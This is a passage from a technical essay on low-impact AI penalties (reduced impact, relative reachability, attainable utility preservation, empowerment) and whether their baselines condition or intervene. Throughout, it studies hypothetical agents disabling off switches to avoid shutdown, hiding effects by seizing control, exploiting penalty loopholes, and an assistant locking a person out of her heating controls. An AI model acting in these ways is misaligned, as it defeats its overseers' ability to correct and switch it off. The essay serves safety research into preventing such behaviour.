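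Relying on the AI's own estimates has another weakness, which Armstrong and Levinstein list among the known issues. The AI calculates R with its own probability module, so R might change if the AI modified that module. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI committed to low impact has a reason to keep its successors committed too, though they do not find this fully reassuring. A careless definition of R could make the problem worse. If R refers to the output of "that box over there", the AI can alter the box, and even a change in how the module's inputs are prepared might alter the penalty.

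### When the AI fails to start

If the AI doesn't start, the people who built it will probably notice. According to Armstrong and Levinstein, they are likely to question their probability estimates and try switching it on again. The blocked signal causes this reaction, which would happen just the same if an engineer secretly cut the wire, so it belongs in the baseline under intervention as well as under conditioning. The builders' reaction is easy to confuse with the AI's change of mind about the gas, because both involve someone drawing conclusions from a blocked signal.

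This baseline can still make the measure understate the AI's impact. Suppose the AI would certainly cause some harm once it was running, and the builders would restart it 95% of the time after a failure. The harm has a probability of 1 given X and 0.95 given ¬X, so the AI appears to add only 0.05. Yudkowsky describes a version with two AIs, each ready to take over the whole task if the other fails to act, and credits Armstrong with noticing it first. Each AI calculates that its inaction would change almost nothing, so each counts as having almost no impact, although together they may have a very large one. He adds that an AI might build such a backup for itself.

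Armstrong's remedy, in *humans get different counterfactuals*, is to send the signal through two stages. The first lets it through 99% of the time, and the second blocks it with a tiny probability ε. People can't tell which stage blocked the signal, but the AI can, and its baseline is the world in which the second stage did. Anyone who finds the AI off will put the probability that the first stage blocked the signal at about 1 − 100ε, which is 99.99% if ε is one in a million. A failure that happens one time in a hundred gives people no reason to abandon their picture of the world, and it is common enough for them to plan for it, perhaps by committing in advance not to try again at once. In the AI's baseline, people then behave as they would after an ordinary failure. The two stages change what ¬X causes, which switching from conditioning to intervention could not do, but the remedy works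 only if people keep to the plan.

Armstrong and Levinstein also put the AI in a box so that nobody outside can see whether it is running. This is meant to stop people from reacting to the AI's mere existence. They still rely on the penalty to keep the AI from doing harm.

### Exempting the AI's advice

An AI that cared only about these penalties would do nothing. Designers could start with a very large weight μ and lower it until the AI acts, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a small step may take it from inaction to dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe weight, because news that the AI has done anything might affect economic policy or the development of other AIs. A commenter on Armstrong's 2013 post pointed out that an AI might make its paperclip and then carefully take over the universe to keep anyone from finding out about the paperclip. Intervening on the switch wouldn't remove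 that incentive, because people's knowledge of the paperclip is a real effect of the AI.

Their solution is to exempt an effect that the designers want by conditioning on it. The AI sends a message O, and the penalty becomes

R = max over V of |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

When the AI is off, another device sends a random message. The baseline is a world in which the AI is off and the device happens to send exactly what the AI would have sent. The penalty is meant to cover all the AI's effects except those that come through the message. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the penalty does not make the message itself safe.

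But the message is a consequence of X, and it can carry information about the world. Suppose the message is used to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. The asteroid is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 positions, and the AI always finds the right one. If the AI is on and the message is "412", the asteroid is at position 412 and the laser hits it. If the AI is off and the random device produces "412", the laser hits with a probability of 1/1,000. The penalty is 0.999, even though the AI did nothing except send the message.

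Removing this error requires holding fixed whatever the AI based its message on. If both sides of the comparison include the fact that the asteroid is in position 412, the laser hits it in both and the penalty is zero. The background information b in the undetectability measure could include that fact only if someone knew it before the AI was switched on, so b would not include what the AI later saw through a telescope.

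Long messages cause another difficulty. A device that types letters at random would produce a given 30-letter sentence less than once in 10⁴² attempts. If there is even one chance in a trillion that a fault started the AI despite the blocked signal, then conditioning on both ¬X and the sentence makes the fault almost certain, and the baseline would contain a running AI. Intervening to set the device's output would avoid this, because the sentence would no longer be evidence about what wrote it.

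Armstrong and Levinstein consider replacing the random device with a chatbot or a person, so that a coherent message is no surprise. The penalty then pushes the AI to imitate the chatbot or person perfectly and do nothing more. To get better advice, they condition instead on a later announcement, A. The owners announce that the AI's advice was good if they multiply their fortune by ten within a year. The AI must now make the world given X and A resemble the world given ¬X and A, in which the owners followed somebody else's advice and got lucky.

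In Armstrong and Levinstein's more precise example, the AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, or a stock is chosen at random if the AI is off. A is the announcement that the chosen stock did better than all the others, so P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000. Conditioning on A works well here. The random choice is equally likely to fall on any stock, so learning that it fell on the winner gives no information about which stock won, and the selected world has an ordinary market. An AI that only predicts the winner also leaves the market ordinary, so the penalty distinguishes it from an AI that rigs the market for a stock of its choice. Armstrong and Levinstein call the rigging AI a "probability pump", because it makes more likely an outcome that could have happened anyway.

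The tenfold fortune is more troublesome because a booming market could also cause it. Suppose one year in 100 is a boom, and randomly chosen advice succeeds in 5% of boom years and 0.01% of others. In a million years without the AI, there would be 500 successes in boom years and 99 in ordinary ones, so the probability of a boom given ¬X and A is 83%. Now suppose the AI picks stocks well enough to succeed half the time in any year and doesn't affect the market. The probability of a boom given X and A is still 1%, so the penalty is at least 0.82 if booms are the only variable. Because the measure conditions on success, it penalizes this AI but would not penalize one that engineered booms until 83% of its successes fell in boom years.

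Armstrong and Levinstein want P(A | ¬X) not to be too low, so that a world where A happens with the AI off is not a strange one. This helps because learning that a rare success happened makes rare explanations for it more likely. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an insider in the office secretly chooses the winning stock. That chance rises to about 9% once we learn that the AI was off and the advice succeeded. But checking P(A | ¬X) alone isn't enough, because designers also need to know what else makes success likely when the AI is off.

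### Two AIs aiming one laser

Saving the Earth from an asteroid would be an enormous impact, so a single low-impact AI would not aim a laser at the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein divide the job between two AIs, Alice for the x-coordinate and Bob for the y-coordinate, each with its own noisy switch. Alice's goal is to give the correct x-coordinate and have a low impact in the worlds where Bob is off. It is indifferent, or nearly so, to what happens in the other worlds. With Bob off, the laser has no y-coordinate and misses, so giving the correct x-coordinate changes very little. The same reasoning applies to Bob and the y-coordinate. Both AIs are almost certainly on, so the laser gets both coordinates and hits the asteroid.

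The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy doubted that this was useful. Commenting on the post in which Armstrong (2017) shared the paper, Kosoy argued that with a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, one could simply build a safe system to solve the mathematical problem. But if the AI has to work out the physics itself, it may produce the "correct" coordinate through an unintended influence on the world.

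The scheme also depends on neither AI finding out about the other. If Alice and Bob are mobile robots, Alice may see Bob at work and must still act as if Bob were off. Armstrong and Levinstein expect each robot to invent complicated explanations for what it sees, and its behaviour to become undefined. Alice is conditioning both on seeing what looks like Bob at work and on Bob being off, which hardly ever occur together. If a hoax or a broken camera could produce the sight of Bob, conditioning makes such an explanation almost certain, and Alice plans as if it were true. If nothing but Bob could produce it, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

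Intervention would give Alice a coherent picture of the world with Bob switched off, but it wouldn't tell her what to do if she sees Bob. Suppose Alice chooses a complete plan in advance, with an action for every possible observation, and judges the plan only by its results with Bob off. She never sees Bob in those worlds, so the plan's instructions for when she does see him can be anything without affecting its score. In *high impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong identifies this as a critical flaw, because Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinates if Bob is off and does something else entirely if Bob is on.

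In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tries to repair the scheme by letting the robot's goals refer only to events whose probability changes by less than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI is on. The probability that a second robot appears changes by far more, so the goals can't depend on that event. They can refer to an asteroid strike, assuming the laser makes one only about ten times less likely. One objection in the comments was that the rule would also allow a hundredfold increase in the chance of nuclear war.

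One suggested remedy was to lower the limit to a factor of two and exempt the rescue by conditioning on a later announcement that the asteroid had missed. But this again selects an odd baseline, because with the other AI off, the asteroid misses mainly because it was never going to hit, while with both AIs on, it may miss because the laser deflected it. The asteroid's original path, which neither AI influenced, would then differ sharply between the two sides of the comparison. Armstrong wrote in the post that he wasn't sure the idea was sound.

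## Do reachability and attainable-utility penalties condition or intervene?

Two later penalties, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, suit agents that act step by step. Both compare what an agent could still achieve after an action with what it could achieve after a no-op. In principle, the no-op values could come from either conditioning or intervention. In the published experiments, both methods give the same values because researchers either simulated the no-op or let the agent try it in a simulated world it could fully observe.

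### Measuring lost and changed options

Relative reachability starts from how quickly an agent can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant states count for less. A state five steps away has reachability γ⁵, and one that the agent can never reach has reachability 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all |S| states:

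d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

where sₜ is the actual state and s′ₜ the baseline. A simpler measure would ask only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, but then breaking one vase would cost as much as breaking a hundred.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, uses goals in place of states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, have the designer supply a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect under the i-th function if it took action a in state s and then pursued that reward as well as possible. With ∅ for the no-op, the penalty is

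penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The designer divides this by a scale, such as Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), multiplies it by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the task reward. The designer hopes that an action which breaks something valuable will affect many goals, including the one the designer should have specified. The penalty is the same for gains in ability as for losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that escapes being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage escaping.

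For a small example, take a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a vase on C. The agent stands on B, and it breaks the vase if it steps onto C. Nothing else moves, and γ is 0.9. There are five possible states, with these reachabilities:

| State to reach | After a no-op | After stepping to A | After stepping to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On A, vase whole | 0.900 | 1.000 | 0 |
| On B, vase whole | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0 |
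| On A, vase broken | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.810 |
| On B, vase broken | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.900 |
| On C, vase broken | 0.900 | 0.810 | 1.000 |

Stepping to C reduces reachability by 0.9 in the first row and by 1 in the second, so the relative reachability penalty is 1.9/5 = 0.38. Stepping to A makes four states slightly harder to reach, and its penalty is 0.07.

For AUP, suppose the first auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that ends with the vase intact, and the second gives 1 for every step that ends with the agent on A. After a no-op, the agent can collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the first goal and, because it reaches A one step late, 9 from the second. Stepping to A makes both values 10, for a penalty of 1. Stepping to C makes them 0 and 8.1, for a penalty of 10.9. Dividing by the scale of 19 gives penalties of 0.05 and 0.57.

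### Where the no-op values come from

The notation Qᵢ(s, ∅) could mean the average result when the agent happened to do nothing, or the result of making it do nothing. In the experiments, it means the second. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) used a perfect model of the environment to compute the outcome of each no-op. Most of the agents in *Conservative Agency* also had perfect models and planned nine steps ahead. A program that copies the current state, sets the action to ∅ and computes what follows is intervening, however rarely the agent would have done nothing in that state.

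Other versions learn the no-op values from experience. Turner and colleagues also tested a "model-free" agent, which estimated its Q-values over 4,000 episodes of random exploration and 2,000 in which it mostly took the action it rated best. These estimates are conditional, since they depend on what happened after the agent took each action. But the agent chose its actions at random or based on a state it could see, so there was no hidden common cause and conditioning gave the same answer as intervening. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) also took no-op outcomes from the agent's own experience. Where the agent had not yet tried a no-op, they assumed that the state would stay the same. The results were similar to those with an exact model, but the assumption would be poor where the state changes without the agent acting, as on a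 motorway.

Outside a simulator, the AUP formula measures a causal effect only if there is overlap for the no-op and no hidden confounding, both at the current step and at the later steps that a Q-value covers. The no-op must also be defined as a specific action, since a drone could "do nothing" by cutting its motors or by hovering.

Suppose that in the corridor, a draught knocks the vase over during the first step on 100 of 1,000 visits to B, whatever the agent does. An earlier controller, which could sense draughts, stood still on all 100 of those visits and on 25 of the others, but the log doesn't record the draughts. The vase survived only 25 of the 125 no-ops, so the no-op's value for the first goal, estimated from the log, is 2 when it should be 9. The estimate for stepping to A is 10, because the controller made that move only when there was no draught.

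| | Penalty for stepping to A | Penalty for breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated no-op | 1 | 9.9 |
| No-op values from the log | 9 | 2.9 |

An agent trained on the log would receive a larger penalty for backing away from the vase than for breaking it. This error comes entirely from conditioning, and using the simulated no-op removes it.

A learned model of the environment can replace the simulator if it is accurate enough. *Look Back* (2026) trains agents with a model that predicts how observations would have changed under other actions, to separate the effect of an action from luck. The method is unbiased if those predictions are exact, and otherwise its bias is bounded by the model's error. In the corridor, a model fitted to the log would have a large error for the baseline action.

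### What happens after the no-op

AUP uses the stepwise baseline, which starts from the agent's current state at every step, so AUP penalizes an effect once and the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. The comparison also depends on what the agent does after the no-op. In Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent does nothing for only one step and then pursues goal i as well as it can.

This can hide a large effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within the first two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. By their calculation, disabling the switch at the first step incurs a penalty of 1, because after a no-op the agent could still disable it at the second step. The penalty would be 1/(1 − γ) if the comparison were with an agent that really shuts down, or 250 with the discount factor of 0.996 used elsewhere in the paper.

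Their solution is an inaction rollout. A model continues both branches with no-ops, so that one branch contains the action followed by inaction and the other contains inaction throughout. Their planning agents continue to step 9 and compare the auxiliary values there, when the agent is still on in one branch and off in the other. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) take a weighted average over all later moments instead:

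RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops from s, and V is the value attainable from that state. The penalty compares RV for the actual state with RV for the baseline state. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage now counts against the action that caused it.

Lindner and colleagues object that an agent in such a rollout can't finish what it has started. For example, an agent that jumps can't prepare to land. They recommend rolling out something other than inaction after the action, such as the agent's current policy. Naiff and Goel discuss letting the agent choose a policy for the next few steps and comparing that with inaction over the same period. The agent could then gain by undoing its effects within the period, and it could still ignore later effects. Naiff and Goel think this may be a reasonable compromise,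 because undoing a recent change is often harmless, whereas people may have come to rely on an old one. All these continuations are interventions on a sequence of actions, so a designer who insists on intervention must still choose among them.

### Failures that remain under a perfect intervention

Confounding in the no-op values can't explain misbehavior by an agent with a perfect model. Turner and colleagues tested several such agents, along with the model-free one, in five grid worlds. Each world had one possible side effect: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. Each AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary goals. Agents scored 1 for completing the task and −2 for causing the side effect.

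| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP, initial-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalty on losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, model-free | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
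| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures with the pallet and the vase come from the baseline. An initial-state baseline makes the agent interfere with the pallet, and a baseline of inaction from the start makes it put the vase back, which researchers call offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) found the same pattern in tests scored from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best possible. In the sushi world, agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored 0 with the initial-state baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. In the vase world, an agent with a discounted relative reachability penalty scored 0 with the inaction baseline, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98.

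Offsetting is sometimes desirable. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase inside if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once it is outside, doing nothing would leave the door open, so the broken vase is now part of the baseline and the agent has no reason to go back and close the door. Comparing against inaction from the start would give it a reason, but would also encourage it to put rescued vases back on conveyor belts. Krakovna and colleagues prefer this baseline, and would prevent harmful offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task is complete.

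Lindner and colleagues see three problems with this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects. Many tasks have no final state to reward. An agent that continues to earn reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, so that the agent leaves those alone but can still undo its other effects. This seems to me the right distinction for the door and the vase, but it requires knowing which effects belong to the task, and the agent can't learn that by simulating the no-op.

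An unsafe no-op also remains unsafe when the simulation is perfect, and using it as the baseline can leave other harm unpenalized. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2018), an agent that would crash its car by doing nothing receives no penalty for spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Following the road might be a better default, but such defaults are hard to define for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a proposal by Kosoy for agents that can hand control to a human at any step. The proposal's reference point is how well an agent would do if it always handed over control.

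Lindner and colleagues also note that many environments are chaotic, so almost any action leads to a very different state than the no-op would. A strong penalty then stops the agent from acting, and a weak one may fail to prevent real harm. Better prediction makes the problem worse because the agent foresees more of the differences. They suggest comparing probabilities instead of single trajectories, as Armstrong and Levinstein do, but if the agent acts on what it observes, these would have to be probabilities under intervention.

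Other failures come from the measure of deviation. In another of their examples, an AI runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger amount of harmless waste. The AI has predicted the effect of each reaction correctly, but the penalty is the same for a kilogram of poison as for a kilogram of oxygen.

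### Paying for other people's reactions

Suppose a robot moves a vase from a high shelf to a table, and a visitor picks it up and drops it. The penalty includes the breakage because the vase would still be on the shelf if the robot had done nothing from the start. This is causally correct, since the visitor's reaction is an effect of moving the vase. But it gives the robot a reason to control the visitor, perhaps by locking the door. Similarly, an AI that discovers a cure for a disease could lower its penalty by keeping the cure secret, since every recovery would count as a change.

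Assuming that the visitor behaves the same way in both worlds does not remove the visitor's contribution. In the world where the robot did nothing, the visitor would reach for an empty table and break nothing, so the robot would still be responsible for the whole breakage.

The stepwise baseline without rollouts avoids the problem because, by the time the visitor reacts, the vase is on the table in both branches. Turner and colleagues intended this baseline to leave room for people to respond to the agent. However, it also lets the agent do damage through people. If the robot persuades the visitor to smash the vase, it is penalized only for what the persuasion changes at that moment. Rollouts put the visitor's predicted reaction back into the penalty, which also restores the robot's incentive to prevent that reaction. Intervening correctly gives the total effect of the robot's action, including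 everything people do because of it, but the designer still has to decide which part of that effect the robot should be penalized for.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues (2020) derive a penalty from the idea that side effects matter because the agent may have to do something else in the same place later. The agent earns an extra reward for still being able to complete a possible future task i, which is to reach some goal state:

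extra reward = β D Σᵢ F(i) E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps it takes to reach the goal from s. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter, and D is 1 at the end of the current task and 1 − γ before that. The baseline state s′ is the state that a default policy, such as doing nothing from the start, would have reached. Because the formula uses the larger of Nᵢ(s) and Nᵢ(s′), the agent gains nothing by making a goal easier to reach than it would have been by default, so it earns no reward for saving the sushi from a hungry customer.

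In the corridor, if all five states are equally likely to be the goal and we leave out β and D, the no-op earns 0.87, stepping to A earns 0.80 and breaking the vase earns 0.49. The two actions therefore earn 0.07 and 0.38 less than the no-op, and these differences equal their relative reachability penalties. The two methods give the same incentives whenever the environment is deterministic and the baseline is the same. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in this case the agent has no incentive to interfere.

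This proof no longer applies when the environment involves chance. Suppose a person enters the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone in those cases and to keep the vase intact in the other 90%. That requires a counterfactual about the particular occasion, not just an intervention. In a simulator, one can rerun the default policy with the same random seed, but they say it is unclear how to do this anywhere else.

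They tested the method on the sushi, vase and box worlds and on two puzzles in which an agent collects coins and can get boxes stuck along the way. The numbers are average side effects per episode, except in the sushi column, which counts interference:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
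| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. The neural network could run on it but still left about one side effect per episode.

### SafeLife and more recent tests

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that both penalties needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried AUP on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid where cells live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward ignores green cells, so the researchers measure side effects by the damage to them. They compare the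 final green cells with those that would have been there if the board had evolved without the agent.

SafeLife has billions of states, too many to learn the values of random goals defined state by state, so Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress each observation into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network learned the Q-values for this reward over a million steps. In most tasks, the agent then trained with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. During that training, the second network supplied both Q(s, a) and Q(s, ∅), without any simulation of the no-op.

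Compared with the same learning algorithm without a penalty, AUP caused 27.8% as many side effects on the easiest building task and 63% as many on a harder one, where it also earned less reward. It still caused three quarters as many on a task of removing cells. On the task where new cells appeared at random, it caused 39% as many side effects and earned 111% as much reward, while a penalty on distance from the initial state usually prevented the agent from earning any reward. The researchers were surprised that using four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than using one. They also note that some environments lack a no-op and that an agent's auxiliary values may not reflect effects far from it.

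A more recent grid-world test shows how much the penalty's effect depends on the default outcome. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, trained agents to reach a goal in a world with breakable vats, using an AUP-style penalty that counted only losses. When a vat was in the way, 99.5% of vats survived with the penalty and 3.8% without it. When a person was trapped in the vat, the agent without the penalty freed the person 98.7% of the time, simply by smashing through the vat. The agent with the penalty did so 0.3% of the time, because a no-op also leaves the person trapped, so ignoring the person incurs no penalty. Adding a reward for improving the trapped person's prospects raised the rate to 99.8%.

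Tong and colleagues learned their auxiliary values from the agent's own experience, using an update rule that never lowers an estimate. This is harmless in a deterministic grid. In a stochastic environment, the value of the no-op would reflect the best outcome the agent had seen after doing nothing, which is neither a conditional nor an interventional average.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty for language-model agents but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. Whether the comparison is causal therefore depends on how each overseer produces its scores.

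## What does empowerment measure if actions are observed and not set?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent later observes. Unlike an attainable-utility penalty, it doesn't require the designer to pick auxiliary goals. Computing it from a log of past behaviour can give 1 bit for an agent that controls nothing and 0 bits for an agent in full control, even though its definition looks causal because it lets the actions vary freely.

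### From mutual information to empowerment

The entropy of a sensor reading S, H(S) = −Σ P(s) log₂ P(s), measures how uncertain the reading is. For a fair coin it is 1 bit. H(S|A) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the action A, and the difference is the mutual information between action and reading:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2016), in *Conditional Dependence via Shannon Capacity*, imagine a city with very few smokers, where smoking always leads to lung cancer. They call the influence of smoking in that city small in fact but large in potential. To measure the potential influence, one holds the conditional probabilities P(s|a) fixed and looks for the mix of actions that gives the most mutual information. The result is the channel capacity:

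C = max over P(a) of I(A;S)

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions to the sensor reading after it. If each sequence fully determines the reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about. They proposed it as a general-purpose drive for animals and robots, since more options tend to help with almost any goal.

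A designer worried about side effects could penalise empowerment to limit the agent's power. Agents that seek empowerment do change their surroundings. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) found that such agents rebuilt a three-dimensional world of blocks in visibly different ways depending on their bodies. But Amodei and colleagues, who considered this penalty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, pointed out that empowerment measures precision of control more than size of impact, so a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment.

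They also warned that an agent penalized for its empowerment might break a vase to remove the option of breaking it. In the three-square corridor, for example, when the agent is on the middle square and the vase is intact on the right-hand one, the agent can bring about four different situations in two steps, so its two-step empowerment is 2 bits. Once the vase is broken, the agent can reach only three situations from the middle square, and its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Breaking the vase therefore reduces its penalty.

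The other use is to penalise an agent for reducing a human's empowerment. That avoids some of these problems, but it makes the source of the probabilities more important, because a designer can't put a person in a simulator and try every action.

### Which probabilities go into the channel?

Klyubin and colleagues describe mutual information as acausal, because it is the same in both directions, and channel capacity as causal, because it requires complete control over the input. In their diagram, nothing influences the actions, as if the agent had "free will".

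The maximisation doesn't supply this control, because it changes how often each action occurs in the formula but leaves P(s|a) unchanged. If those probabilities come from a log in which something else influenced both the action and the reading, the capacity will be wrong too.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, therefore require the interventional probabilities, P(s|do(a)). They allow observed data instead if one can rule out that the action and the reading share a cause or that the reading influences the action. Gao and colleagues, who estimate capacity from samples, likewise assume no confounders. They also require a form of overlap, in which the mix of actions that achieves capacity must not use any action vastly more often than it appears in the data.

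Some definitions of empowerment don't distinguish between observing an action and setting it. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, uses an ordinary conditional probability of observations given actions. This notation causes no problems in a simulator that tries out each action, but it leaves unclear whether logged data is enough, for example when someone estimates a language-model agent's empowerment from transcripts.

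In the dam example, the harmless gate's capacity is about 0.17 bits when calculated from the log and zero under intervention. The harmful gate's capacity is about 0.06 bits from the log and about 0.014 under intervention. Capacity has no sign, so using the log here can't make the harmful gate look protective, but it overstates that gate's influence by a factor of about four.

### A lamp that follows a hidden coin

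In the extreme case, the action and the sensor reading both copy a hidden fair coin. Suppose a man is equally likely to want his lamp on or off each evening, and presses "on" or "off" accordingly. The button is disconnected, but his smart-home assistant has already used a camera to guess what he wants and set the lamp to match.

In the log, the lamp always matches the button. P(s|a) is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, so the observed channel has a capacity of 1 bit, the maximum for two actions. If a visitor instead chooses the button by flipping a separate coin, the lamp still follows the man's wish. It is on half the time whichever button the visitor presses, so the interventional capacity is zero.

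Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, use a network of this kind to separate correlation from what they call information flow. They compare their idea to putting dye in a river: to find out where information goes, inject some that has no connection with anything already in the system. For an action and a reading, the flow is

flow(A→S) = Σₐ P(a) Σₛ P(s|do(a)) log₂ [P(s|do(a)) / Σₐ′ P(a′) P(s|do(a′))]

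The flow is the mutual information we would find if someone assigned actions at their usual frequencies but independently of everything else. For the button and the lamp, the observed mutual information is 1 bit and the flow is zero. Empowerment replaces the usual frequencies P(a) with those that make the flow largest.

### A regulator that cancels every disturbance

The opposite error is harder to fix. Suppose cold and mild days are equally likely, and a woman heats her flat only on cold days. Her flat is always comfortable, but it would be uncomfortable if she heated it on a mild day or left the heating off on a cold one. In symbols, the weather D is a fair coin, her action is A = D, and the flat is uncomfortable (S = 1) only when A and D differ.

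In the log, the flat is comfortable whether the heating is on or off, so the mutual information between heating and comfort is zero, and so is the capacity of the observed channel. Yet on any given day, the person who controls the heating can decide whether the flat will be comfortable, which is 1 bit of control.

Intervention alone doesn't find this bit. If someone forces the heating on every day, the flat is uncomfortable on half the days, and the same happens with the heating forced off. So P(s|do(a)) is one half in every case, and its capacity is still zero. The calculation also has to take the weather as known. Salge and colleagues (2013) call the result state-dependent empowerment:

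E(D) = Σ P(d) max over P(a) of I(A;S | D=d)

with the actions set as before. They report a proof that an agent's empowerment never falls when one takes more of the world's state into account. For the heating it rises from 0 to 1 bit.

| Bits | Button and lamp | Heating and comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in the log | 1 | 0 |
| Capacity of the observed channel | 1 | 0 |
| Capacity with the action set | 0 | 0 |
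| The same, with the wish or the weather known | 0 | 1 |

Recording the weather wouldn't let us get the last figure from the log either. The woman never heats the flat on a mild day, so the log has no overlap and leaves undefined what would happen if she did. Information flow also misses her control. She always takes the same action in given weather, so setting actions in their usual proportions produces no variation to measure. The action she never takes is included only when we maximise over possible mixes of actions.

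A penalty based on the log would protect her badly. An assistant could take over the heating, run it exactly as she did and lock her out of the controls. Her estimated empowerment would be zero before and after the takeover, so the assistant would receive no penalty. The same mistake would make a highly competent AI controller look powerless, because it lets nothing go wrong.

*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes a measure that finds the connection without maximising, by corrupting a single arrow in the causal graph and calculating how far the joint distribution moves. The paper argues that information flow and several rival measures violate intuitive requirements even in networks of three variables or fewer. If the flat receives a random heating signal in place of her actual choice, she has a 50/50 chance of being comfortable, and the proposed measure comes to 1 bit. Calculating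 it still requires knowing what the flat would do with the wrong signal, which the log doesn't contain.

### Why feedback calls for directed information

Most calculations of empowerment are open-loop, meaning the agent commits to a whole sequence of actions before it sees any results. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can depend on what the agent has observed. For example, the woman has no control over whether her flat will be comfortable if she has to programme the heating before she knows the weather, but she has 1 bit of control if she can look out of the window first.

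Feedback also makes the ordinary mutual information between a sequence of actions and a sequence of readings an unreliable measure of the agent's influence. Suppose an agent sees a fair coin land and then repeats the result with its next action, and nothing else happens. The two sequences share 1 bit, but that information went from the world to the agent.

The information theorist James Massey proposed directed information in 1990 for channels with feedback. Over T steps it is

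Σₜ I(A₁,…,Aₜ; Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁)

At each step, directed information counts only what the actions so far add to the prediction of the new reading, beyond what earlier readings already give. It is zero for the agent that repeats the coin. Suppose the woman at the window decides at random each day whether the flat should be comfortable and sets the heating to match. The heating by itself then has no mutual information with comfort, but it has 1 bit once we condition on the weather she saw. Salge and colleagues (2013) credit an earlier researcher with using directed information for closed-loop empowerment. They expected feedback to make little difference in most scenarios.

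*Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) uses directed information both from actions to observations and from past observations to actions. The two add up to the total mutual information between the action and observation sequences. If everything passes through an interface that carries at most b bits, their sum can't exceed b. An agent that uses most of a narrow interface's capacity to influence the world therefore has little left for learning about it.

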